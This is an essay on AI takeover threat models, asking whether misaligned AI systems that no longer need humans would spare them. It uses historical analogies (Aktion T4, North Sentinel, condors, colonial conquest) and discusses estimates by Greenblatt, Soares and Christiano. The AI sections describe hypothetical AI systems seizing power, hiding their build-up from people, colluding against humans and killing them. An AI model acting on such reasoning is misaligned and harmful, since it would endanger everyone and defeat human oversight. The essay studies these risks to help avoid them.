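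Wildlife losses from war are also sometimes easier to reverse than losses from development. In Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park, war and the hunting that followed killed more than 90% of the large animals, but by 2018 their numbers were back to 80% of the pre-war level. A savanna under a city will not recover while people live there. But a small population may never recover from even a short war. The last wild northern white rhinos disappeared from Garamba, in north-eastern Congo, after conflict in the 1990s disrupted anti-poaching efforts, and the only two surviving animals are both females in captivity.

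### How far animals can stand in for people

The African evidence is most relevant to cases where people's safety depends on a power's regard for them. An elephant in a national park has no power over its government, and it stays alive partly because someone chose to pay rangers to guard it. War can remove that protection without anyone deciding that elephants should die. If a power spares people only because it is willing to give up a little for them, a war could endanger them in the same way, by taking away the resources or attention that kept them safe.

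The parallel has limits. Many African animals die in wartime because people want their meat or tusks, not just because they are exposed to the war, and an AI system has no use for meat. On the other hand, people depend on farms, electricity and transport, while wild antelope do not. Cranes would do well in a border zone that had none of these for 70 years, but people living there would starve unless someone brought them food.

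Fewer than 200 people live in Daeseong-dong, a South Korean village inside Korea's demilitarized zone. They pay no taxes and the men are exempt from military service, but they live under a curfew and need soldiers to guard their fields. South Korea wants a village there as a symbol, and supplies everything the villagers cannot grow. Their comfort is evidence that people can live well beside a frozen conflict when one side has a reason to look after them, but we can learn little from it about people whom neither side values.

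People can also see danger coming and organize against it, as the Marshallese did with their petition. This gives them a chance that animals lack, but it could turn them from bystanders into a threat. Animals also have human defenders inside the states that fight. Game wardens and foreign donors helped restore Gorongosa, but there might be no misaligned AI system that would do the same for people.

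Biologists also count populations, which is a poor measure of harm to people. Gorongosa's herds recovered because the survivors had young, and conservationists can reasonably call that a success. A war that killed nine people in ten would still be a catastrophe even if the survivors' descendants refilled the cities a century later.

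## People kept alive and well without being needed

India gets no taxes, work or soldiers from the people of North Sentinel, a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Andaman Sea. The government estimates that 50 people live there, and Boursorama's *Inde* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 150. They hunt, gather and fish, and they have attacked many of the outsiders who came near. They are as unneeded as the people of Rongelap were, but India sends ships and aircraft to keep others away from them. Their long survival shows that unneeded people are not always doomed.

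### An island closed to visitors

The legal basis is The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette's *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*. Under it, the chief commissioner, who governed the islands for Delhi, could declare any mainly tribal area a reserve and forbid outsiders to enter without a pass. Anyone who broke the rule faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. A notice of April 1957 made North Sentinel a reserve. The reserve now extends 5 kilometres out to sea, and according to The News Minute's *John Chau's death in Andaman*, nobody may fish there.

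The government itself kept visiting for decades. National Geographic reports that its attempts at contact usually ended with a volley from the beach, though the islanders twice accepted coconuts in the early 1990s. The anthropologist Anstice Justin joined missions between 1986 and 2004. In Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe*, he recalls wading ashore with a sack of coconuts and seeing no sign of unfriendliness.

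India now follows what a minister called an "eyes-on and hands-off" practice, in which patrols watch the island from a distance and nobody lands. NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* reports that he told parliament the reason was respect for the islanders' way of life. There was also the precedent of the Great Andamanese, on whose land the British built a penal colony in 1858. Their numbers fell by as much as 99%, largely through disease, according to the campaign group Survival International.

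In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. The police arrested people who had helped him get there but did not try to punish the islanders. They tried to recover his body but gave up without forcing a landing. A state that cared only about its authority would probably have sent armed men ashore. The islanders' arrows could not have stopped the Indian navy, so fear is a poor explanation for this restraint.

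A better rival explanation is that India gives up very little by sparing the Sentinelese, whose island is small and surrounded by reefs. The land is worth much more on Great Nicobar, at the other end of the archipelago, which lies close to the main shipping route between the Indian Ocean and the Pacific. The 1957 notice that made North Sentinel a reserve also listed Great Nicobar, home of the Shompen, some of whom also avoid outsiders, but India has begun building a port, an airport and housing there. Manish Chandi, a researcher who worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that the project overlaps with the Shompen's homes and foraging grounds and that they have not consented.

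The 1956 regulation did little to prevent this, because it lets the administration redraw a reserve's limits and allot reserved land to outsiders in the public interest. The government says it will not displace the Shompen, and nobody is hunting them as settlers hunted Native Californians. But under the same law, India protects people less well where it wants their land, so its regard for these peoples seems real but limited. Rivalry with China also works against the Shompen, because India values Great Nicobar partly as a base for watching the Chinese navy.

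North Sentinel also faces pressure from outsiders. Trawlers and poachers enter the islands' protected waters and take sharks, lobsters and turtles that the tribes eat. Scientific American's *The American Killed by Asian Islanders Hoped to Save Their Souls* reports that in 2018, a few months before Chau's death, the Home Ministry eased its rules on foreign visitors to the tribal islands to promote tourism. The ban under the 1956 regulation still applied. In March 2025 another American, hoping to become famous on YouTube, landed on the island for five minutes with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. He spent 25 days in jail. In February 2026 the police arrested two fishermen near the island.

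Justin thinks isolation can't last and wants carefully regulated meetings, so that someone can at least warn the islanders about intruders. Survival International replies that the islanders have made it clear they do not want contact. M. Sasikumar, another anthropologist, also argues for leaving them alone, according to The Quint. Both sides want the islanders to survive, and both rely on the Indian state to keep everyone else out. If the state lost interest in protecting them, poachers could harm the islanders even if no official wanted that.

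### Pensions and care

Unlike the Sentinelese, many old and severely disabled people cannot feed themselves, so a state has to do much more for them than leave them in peace.

England's poor law of 1601 required each parish to support people who were too old, lame or blind to work. Parishes gave very little, and later often gave it inside a workhouse. National schemes began with a German law of 1889 that gave pensions to disabled workers and to those over 70, funded by workers, employers and the state. Denmark introduced tax-funded pensions in 1891, New Zealand in 1898 and Britain in 1908. The United States created federal old-age pensions in 1935 and extended the system to disabled workers in 1956. Rich countries now spend around 8% of national output on public pensions.

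Votes explain part of this. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped to win workers away from the socialists, and adult men could vote for the German parliament. Pensioners today vote in large numbers, and politicians who cut their income usually regret it. But most of the first British pensioners were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections. Their relatives' votes may have mattered instead, since many of these women had sons who could vote and who had been paying for their food and coal until the pension arrived.

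Pensions are also a kind of insurance. A healthy worker of thirty may support a scheme for old and injured people because he expects to be old and might be injured. This motive fits the German scheme well, because that scheme paid only those who had contributed. It explains much less about care for someone born with a severe intellectual disability, since an adult taxpayer no longer runs that risk himself, although his next child might.

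Many people also think it is wrong to let the helpless starve. Religious houses fed and nursed strangers for centuries before there were general elections, and many states still care for disabled people who have no family, vote or savings. Moral conviction best explains this care. It did not ensure good care, and many of the asylums that states built in the nineteenth century were overcrowded and cruel.

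The other explanations all depend on people whom the state needs or fears. A son's worry about his mother affects a government only if it wants something from him or could lose office by ignoring him. The insurance explanation works because the people who decide expect to grow old themselves. If a power needed nobody and could not grow old, the only remaining reason to keep people alive and well would be its own moral conviction.

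### The killing of disabled patients

Germany had been paying pensions to disabled workers for almost fifty years when its government began killing disabled patients. In October 1939 Hitler signed a note, backdated to the first day of the war, that let chosen doctors give incurable patients a "mercy death". Historians call the programme Aktion T4, after its headquarters at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin.

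The office collected forms on more than 200,000 patients and sent copies of each form to three medical experts from a group of forty. T4-Denkmal's *The registration form procedure* explains that each expert wrote a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for survival. If the experts disagreed, a senior doctor decided. By August 1941, staff at six institutions had gassed about 70,000 people, roughly a third of those registered.

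Patients' capacity for work strongly influenced who died. Those who could work productively and independently were the most likely to survive, according to T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*. People who could only weave mats or glue bags were in great danger, as were bedridden or restless patients who took up more of the nurses' time. More women than men died, mainly because doctors rated women's work in the institutions lower. Despite the regime's obsession with heredity, whether an illness was hereditary made no difference in practice.

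The regime had also taught people to think of patients as an expense. Hohendorf (2016) includes a slide from a Hitler Youth filmstrip showing a patient whose 16 years in an institution had cost 35,000 Reichsmarks, or about 6 marks a day.

This may look like proof that people die once nobody needs them. But patients like these had been just as unneeded in the 1920s, when the German state paid for their care, and Britain did not gas its patients during the war. Lack of need cannot explain a change that took place while need stayed low. The Nazi leadership had much less regard for disabled people than earlier governments had, and the war gave it uses for their hospital beds and food. (Wartime had been dangerous for patients before. About 70,000 died in German asylums during the First World War, mostly from hunger and disease, with no order to kill them.)

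### Why protest helped, and how little

The programme was supposed to be secret. Staff sent relatives letters giving pneumonia or an infection as the cause of death, but they made mistakes. Some families received letters saying that appendicitis had killed a man whose appendix had been removed years before. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from his pulpit. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home disabled would be in danger too. His defence of the patients thus appealed to the fears of people the regime needed.

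Some Nazi officials wanted to hang him. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would then lose the support of Catholics in the region for the rest of the war. On 24 August, two months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients. German History in Documents and Images attributes this to the protests. They were probably part of the reason, but T4's planners had also just reached their target of killing about 70,000 people. Many of their staff soon moved to occupied Poland to help murder Jews.

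The halt did not save most of the patients. Doctors had never stopped killing disabled children, and within months the regime ordered the killing of adults to continue more secretly. Staff in ordinary hospitals now killed them with drugs and starvation. Hohendorf puts the total at about 300,000 dead by 1945, so more than three quarters of the victims died outside the central gassing programme. Other counts are lower, including one of at least 200,000 cited in Fandom's *Action T4*.

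The return to secrecy makes sense if the regime cared about what the public knew and had no concern for the patients. Let s be what a government saves by killing one patient, k the number of people it needs who would object, p the chance that they find out, and c what each person's anger costs it. A government with no regard for the patient spares him only if

k × p × c > s

Suppose a government would gain 100 units by killing a patient but lose 50 for each of his five relatives who found out. If they are certain to find out, it would lose 250 units, so it leaves him alone. If secrecy cuts the chance to one in five, the expected loss is only 50, so it kills him. A government that faces protest can therefore stop killing or hide it better, and the German government mostly hid it. If a government needed nobody and had nothing to fear from anyone, c, the loss from each relative's anger, would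 be zero, and that anger would not protect a patient however many relatives he had.

Officials seem to have understood the importance of k. The T4 form had a space to record whether a patient received regular visits, and from whom. From 1940 the regime also killed Jewish patients regardless of how well they could work. It did not want the goodwill of their families, so their families could not protect them.

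The case is also discouraging about whether the people a government needs will refuse to take part. Forty medical experts, mostly successful psychiatrists, agreed to mark the forms. Even before the programme began, some directors of institutions had drawn up their own plans to save money on their patients' food. The regime depended on these men, and few of them refused, though any of them could have.

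The war both harmed and helped the patients. Hitler reportedly said in 1935 that he would wait for a war to carry out "euthanasia", because people would resist it less then. But a government fighting for its survival also had to worry about morale in Westphalia. A regime without rivals would have had less need for the hospital beds, but also less reason to listen to a bishop.

### Horses after the tractor

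In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to farm horses, which tractors had made unnecessary. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

Much of this decline came from farmers breeding fewer foals. If breeding had stopped in 1915 and one animal in twenty had died each year, 26 million would have shrunk to about 2.6 million by 1960 without any slaughter. Farmers went on breeding some horses, so the death rate must have been higher, partly because of slaughter. From the 1920s American companies canned horse meat as dog food and bought wild horses from the western ranges. We can't tell from the totals how many animals died early, because owners had always sold worn-out horses for their hides and meat.

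Horse numbers later recovered. The American Horse Council, an industry group, counted about 9 million horses in 2005 and about 7 million in 2017, most of them used for recreation, shows and racing. Its figures include animals that the farm counts left out, so the recovery was smaller than it looks. People who ride for pleasure still want something from a horse, and most of these animals would not exist if nobody enjoyed riding. An owner who pays to keep a lame horse in a field for ten years is showing regard for it, but many owners sell a lame horse instead.

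Being needed did not give horses good lives. In the nineteenth century, a horse that pulled a city streetcar often wore out within about five years. There are far fewer horses today than in 1915, but many of them live more comfortably. A child's pony, for example, is usually better off than a streetcar horse was.

Horse owners could let the population shrink by not breeding their mares, but people have children without asking their rulers. A power that wanted fewer of them soon would have to stop births by force or kill people.

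### A bird that costs more than it earns

By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. They are huge vultures that eat dead animals, and ranchers and hunters had shot and poisoned them for more than a century. By 1987 biologists had captured every wild bird. They bred condors in zoos and began releasing them in 1992. There are now more than 500, over half of them in the wild.

The condor programme had cost more than $35 million by 2007, when about 300 condors were alive, which is over $100,000 a bird. California also banned lead ammunition, because condors die of lead poisoning after eating the remains of animals shot with it. Hunters who paid more for copper bullets got nothing from the condors. Some people enjoy watching condors, but most taxpayers who paid for the programme will never see one, so this is about as close as a real case gets to people protecting animals purely out of regard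 for them.

It was also cheap for a country as rich as the United States, and the regard was mainly for the species. To save it, biologists took every surviving bird out of the wild. A power that regarded humanity in the same way might be content to keep a few hundred people.

### Regard, hidden need and human protectors

Regard and need are often mixed together in these cases, but in different proportions.

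| Who was protected | Evidence of regard | What else protected them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Sentinelese | India pays for patrols and did not retaliate for Chau's death | India has little use for their island |
| Old and disabled people | States support even those with no family or vote | Relatives, voters and workers who expect to need help themselves |
| German patients, August 1941 | Almost none from the regime | The regime needed the people who protested |
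| American horses | Some owners keep animals they can no longer ride | People want to ride and race them |
| Condors | Taxpayers and hunters bear the cost | Some people enjoy watching them |

The Sentinelese and the condors are the best evidence that a strong power can spare the weak for their own sake, though protecting them costs little. Governments support old and disabled people at much greater expense, partly out of regard for them, but that motive is hard to separate from the wishes of voters and relatives. The German case shows what can happen when a government loses that regard and only the anger of voters and relatives restrains it.

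Every protector in these cases was human, and so were the people who carried out its decisions. The officials who leave North Sentinel alone know what it is like to have a home and to fear strangers, and the voters who pay for nursing homes have parents. People defended even the condor only because many of them feel for animals, which they probably would not do if they had never learned to care for each other. A government that set out to clear North Sentinel would also need sailors willing to do it and judges willing to allow it, and it would risk being exposed by photographs. So although these cases show that humans sometimes protect those who can do nothing for them, we cannot infer from them how a power with no human members would behave.

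## Whether AI systems could do without people, and what they would then do

Every power in the historical cases was made up of people. No power made up entirely of AI systems exists yet, and in late 2026 one could not last long, because people make the chips AI systems run on and supply their electricity.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing in number without any physical or mental work from people. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair whatever broke and keep their power plants running. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. An AI power that needed no human subjects would have to be self-sufficient in roughly this sense.

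### The work that people still do

AI systems have already taken over part of the work that improves them. Anthropic said in 2026 that its AI system Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People still review this code, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the work could go on without them.

The need for human review limits how much AI can speed up research. The Next Web reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of review. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could go at most five times as fast unless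 AI took over some of the review too.

The physical work takes far more people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines TSMC uses to print the finest patterns on those chips, had more than 40,000. The United States alone has roughly 800,000 electricians, some of whom wire data centres and the power stations that supply them. Most of these people also work for customers who have nothing to do with AI, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of work AI systems rely on than to the number of workers those systems need.

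Engineers have never written down much of what they know. The research group AI Impacts points out that they pass this knowledge on through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organizations have found it hard to copy. An AI system that killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy what keeps it running. Perhaps it could work out how to do all their work itself, but it could not be confident of that without testing it first.

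A system that waited would run less risk, because it would not have to match today's chip output right away. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, chips can run for a long time if kept cool and clean, and robots can repair one another. With enough capable robots, an AI system might survive on existing equipment while it learned to make chips by a slower, simpler method. So AI systems may be able to survive without people well before they can replace everything people now do for them.

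### Needed for a while, or needed for good

If AI systems needed people only until they had built enough robots, that need would give them a reason to keep those people alive only until then. They could promise to look after people permanently in return for help, but nobody could make them keep the promise once they no longer needed help. The same commitment problem makes a ruler's offer to disarmed rebels hard to believe.

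*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about such a period. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people, more than a few per cent, accept them as a government and help them win a global war. The survivors lead pleasant lives under the AI systems, which meanwhile build a fleet of robots and an economy that needs no people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate. Then the systems use the living world, including the people, as fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not as a prediction.

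People might notice that they are losing control and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts of a slow loss of human control, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the danger and no meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize, and to react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. The criticism is fair, but the effect of opposition depends heavily on when it comes. Chip engineers can stop the supply of chips by going on strike while AI systems depend on the engineers, but the same strike might have no effect ten years later if the systems no longer need them.

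An AI power that always needed human workers would be safer for people, though perhaps only for those workers. If it needed 200,000 engineers and electricians, it would have a reason to feed them and to stop them from leaving, as Russian landowners stopped their peasants. It would have no direct use for the other eight billion people, whose survival might then depend on whether the engineers and electricians could insist on it.

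### Having a job and being unable to live on it

Even if AI systems could do every job better than people, their owners might still gain by employing people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in an hour a machine can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs, while a person can produce one design or one repair. In the time the machine takes to make a repair, it could have produced five designs, while a person could have produced only one in the time they take. The machine's owner therefore gains by leaving repairs to people and paying them less than five designs for each. Economists say that people have a comparative advantage in repairs.

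A person who makes ten repairs a day can earn almost 50 designs. She also needs food and heat, which take land and energy that machines could use. If the owners of that land and energy sell to the highest bidder, she has to pay them at least what they would earn from machines.

| What her land and energy would earn from machines each day | The most she can earn each day | What she has left |
| --- | --- | --- |
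| 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 50 | −30 |

Trade makes her better off in every row, because without it she could produce only ten designs a day. But in the last row she starves even though she has work and a comparative advantage. Critch and Tsimerman imagine this on a large scale in another scenario, where covering farmland with solar panels and machinery becomes more profitable than growing food.

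Matthew Barnett thinks wages will probably fall this low in the long run. He argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that adding AI workers to an economy lowers wages unless everything they work with grows too. He starts from a standard formula in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K, such as machines and buildings:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

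A worker's wage is the extra output from adding one more worker. If production also depends on a fixed supply of land, the exponents on labour and capital, a and b, add up to less than 1, and multiplying both labour and capital by n changes wages by a factor of n^(a + b − 1). For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, a thousand times as much labour and capital would cut wages in half. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep wages unchanged.

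Barnett expects technology to keep up for many years, since AI systems could also do research, but he does not think it can improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to live, because workers starved and the survivors became scarce and earned more. AI workers would remove this floor if they could run on less energy than people need. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

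In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. AI systems eventually take on every kind of work that must expand for the economy to grow, such as producing energy, though people may still do some of it. People may also keep jobs in fields such as hospitality and the arts, which can stay the same size without limiting growth elsewhere. A person's wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If replacing a nurse takes 1,000 units of computing power worth 5 cents a day each, she can earn at most $50 a day, however rich the economy becomes.

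People's share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. On those figures, ten billion people would provide one part in 10^26 of the total computation. But their total wages would be no lower than before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending some workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise total output, and in a competitive market somebody would already have moved them.

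Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone would then have to outbid machines for them. He and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about how scarce land and energy will be. Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply, while Barnett expects physical limits to outweigh this eventually. Restrepo is probably more accurate about the first decades, and Barnett about a world where AI systems have filled most of the available land with machines.

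There is also a more general historical reason to doubt that wages will collapse. Workers have received roughly 50% to 60% of national income for about 200 years, although machines have taken over nearly all the tasks that people did in 1800. Cheaper goods left customers with money to spend on other things that workers still had to make, and new machines created new jobs. Less skilled workers also became richer while trading with growing numbers of people who were better than them at everything. But those more skilled people needed food too, and employers could not manufacture more of them by spending more money. Earlier machines also always left some tasks that only people could do, while the current dispute is about what happens when no such tasks are left.

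All these arguments assume that somebody enforces contracts and property rights. That enforcement matters more than the wage. If the woman in the last row of the table owned the land and energy that sustain her, she could live on that land without paying anyone and still earn her 50 designs. Restrepo similarly says that income from wages and land together would rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Barnett also thinks people might live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity, but he does not rule out that others could take their wealth by force.

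A misaligned AI system that controlled everything would not have to pay her rent or respect her title. It could gain 80 designs a day from her land but only 50 from her work, so keeping her alive would leave it with 30 fewer designs a day. AI systems might still want secure property among themselves, and the laws that protected their property might protect hers too. This hope is reasonable but not very strong, because settlers in California had courts and land titles during the gold rush, and those laws mostly did not protect Native people.

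### An estimate of the deaths after a takeover

In notes on takeover published by Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized practically all power, about half of the people then alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. The first number is an average over many possible outcomes, including some in which hardly anyone dies.

Greenblatt describes several ways AI systems might cause mass death. They might kill people to gain or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Weaker systems might kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Once in control, AI systems might expand industry so far that people could no longer live on Earth, for example by boiling the oceans. They might also want people dead or want to alter them, and Greenblatt counts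 it as death if an AI system changes someone into a very different person without consent.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Harm short of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

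The last row applies only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. Together, the three causes give a chance of extinction of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are all personal guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Such estimates can also change quickly. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to 20%.

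### How little regard might be enough

The main reason Greenblatt's estimates are not higher is that he thinks AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. Sparing people would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month. They would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. So even an AI system with almost no regard for people might keep them alive.

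Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, makes the same argument in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimates that killing everyone could increase an AI system's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more on things they barely care about.

Even so, people might live badly. Greenblatt notes that an AI system that cared only slightly about people might keep them in a shelter and destroy the oceans.

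He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least this much regard, or some outside reason to act as if they did, at about 85%. Aliens might one day pay them to keep people alive, for instance. He then allows a 20% chance that it would not be enough, perhaps because the systems were impatient or competing with each other. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. But a reader who commented on his notes could not put the chance that AI systems would care even a little above 10% to 15%. If 12% replaces 85% in the calculation, the result falls from about 70% to about 10%. The low cost of sparing people therefore settles very little until we know how likely AI systems are to have any regard for them at all.

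Another reader of the notes by Redwood Research objected that someone who cares slightly about something won't necessarily devote a slight share of their resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI system might mildly prefer that people live but want an extra galaxy more, and a billionth of everything it could reach might well include a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight regard he means a willingness to give up the billionth. That answers the objection to his reasoning but makes the 85% harder to accept, since many systems that mildly prefer human survival would not meet that definition.

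### People who are in the way and might build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that people would be both in the way and dangerous. An indifferent AI system could burn plants and animals for energy. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning all the living things on a square metre of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. If so, the gain would be small. But he adds that the system could use the sun as well, and that life on Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with machines to collect the energy.

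People would be in danger because, having built one superintelligent system, they might build another that could compete with it. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI system to kill everyone than to watch them forever and defend itself against whatever they built. If so, people would be in the same danger as the useless but rebellious group in the model of mass killing.

One reply is that guarding people would also take few resources. A participant in the same discussion suggests that an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using little more than the resources needed to feed that person. Without access to advanced chips, people could not train a rival anyway. I doubt an established AI power would have much to fear from people under those conditions. Soares's argument is stronger for the months just after a takeover, when people might still have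 hidden computers and the AI system might not yet have guards everywhere.

Soares and Greenblatt both think that people would die if AI systems had all the power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive, but they disagree about how likely such a motive is. Soares believes that making an AI system care about people even slightly is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He also warns that a system which did care might not preserve people as they are. Humans who set out to protect nature might change it to stop wild animals from suffering, and an AI system might likewise replace people with a version it liked better.

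### If the systems fight each other

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between AI systems. As a group, the systems would gain almost nothing by wrecking the places where people live to save a few days, but those days could decide which system wins. Suppose two equally large systems each double their industry every month. If one stops for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. If a single system were in control, the same pause would only make it reach a given size a month later. Competition can therefore turn a negligible loss into one that only a system with a great deal of regard for people would accept.

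The rules that protect civilians in human wars might not work in wars involving AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers war between people and AI systems of roughly human strength. He argues that enemies can agree on limits more easily when both have something similar to protect, as when each side agrees to spare the other's cities. AI systems may have no civilians, so people would have no equivalent restraint to offer in return. In a war between two AI systems, neither side might have any people it wanted the other to spare.

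The best objection is that intelligent systems should find a way not to fight. Suppose two of them dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Goldstein uses this kind of bargaining model to explain why most disputes between states do not end in war. Soares also doubts that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

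But Goldstein's explanation of why bargaining fails could apply to AI systems too. Suppose one of the two expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% next year because its rival is improving faster. By then the rival could get 70 from a war, after costs, so it would accept no less in a bargain. That would leave the declining system with at most 30, so it would do better to fight now for 40. Sudden gains in ability would make such situations common. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might solve the problem by making promises they could not break, but nobody knows whether they will be able to do this.

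Rivalry also gives the most ambitious system a lot of influence. Greenblatt notes that some AI systems may not want rapid industrial growth. If one such system ruled alone, people might escape the harm from growth, but if it had rivals, any of them could expand rapidly unless the others stopped it by agreement or force. The more rogue systems there are during the struggle for power, the more likely one of them would gain from something like a pandemic.

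### If the systems need allies

Before they became self-sufficient, rival AI systems might compete for human help. People would still run power stations and chip factories, and many would have weapons. Greenblatt suggests that an AI system might kill fewer people for a time to keep human allies. This is the strongest argument for rivalry. People would be in a similar position to the Native nations around the Great Lakes when France and Britain both wanted their help.

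The experience of the Iroquois also suggests the main objection to relying on rivalry, since their bargaining position weakened after France left. An AI system would stop needing human allies once it had won or had built enough robots. Until then, the people who helped one system would be a target for the others, as the Iroquois were when an American army burned their towns. Rivalry could still help if people used the time to gain something concrete, such as control of the only factories that could make advanced chips, but it would help much less if they received only promises.

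*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people could not play AI systems off against each other in this way for long. It imagines a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want. The tribe offers each nation help against the other. The two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, so they learn about both offers, make each other better ones, and eventually agree to divide the land. AI systems might have the same advantage, because they could exchange messages too quickly or subtly for people to follow.

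AI systems might also be able to trust each other more than they could trust people. The essay suggests that they could jointly build a successor whose goals combined theirs in agreed proportions, inspect its code and hand over their resources to it. People could not join such an agreement if they did not know how to write their goals in code or check whether the successor shared them.

A commenter on the essay thinks it ignores systems that are partly aligned with people. Those systems might find protecting humanity the easiest goal to agree on, and form a coalition against the rest. The commenter compares them to the democracies that fought together in the Second World War. This is the best objection to the essay, but it gives no reason to expect such a coalition unless some systems have at least a little regard for people.

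Agreement among AI systems could be good for people even if only a few of the systems care slightly about them. Suppose ten systems share power and one of them would give up a billionth of its resources to save people. If the ten are racing, that system may be unable to risk even a short delay. If they can make binding agreements, it could give the others some of its resources in return for delaying too, and each would ask for very little because each would lose very little. Coordination is therefore most dangerous to people while they still have power or property that the systems could take by acting together. Once people have lost both, coordination may allow one sympathetic system to save them.

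If no system has any regard for people, neither arrangement offers them much. The systems could divide up the Earth peacefully and leave people out of the agreement. People would then be harmed by the peace, as Colombia's forests were when peace allowed ranchers to move in.

### Comparisons with colonial conquest

Writers on AI risk often support these arguments with examples of conquest. A commenter on Soares's essay expects rival AI systems to cooperate against people because colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered the world. The essay about the tribe also mentions rival colonizers who worked together to enslave native people.

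Rivals can cooperate at the expense of people who have no place in the negotiations, and they don't need to like or trust each other much to do it. The Scramble for Africa is perhaps the best example. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, but their governments settled the dispute without a war.

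But the Scramble is a poor guide to what happens to people nobody needs. The colonial powers wanted Africans to grow crops, collect rubber, build railways and pay taxes, and they conquered much of the continent with African soldiers. The rival colonizers in the essay also need people's work, which is why they enslave them. When the European powers fought each other in the First World War, the British army in East Africa needed porters to carry its supplies, and roughly 100,000 African porters died in its service, mostly from disease and exhaustion. An AI system with enough robots would not need porters, though its war might kill people in other ways.

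African rulers could also sometimes exploit European rivalry. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought weapons from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years. The essay's tribe has nothing like Menelik's army, so the weakness that leads to its defeat is largely an assumption of the story.

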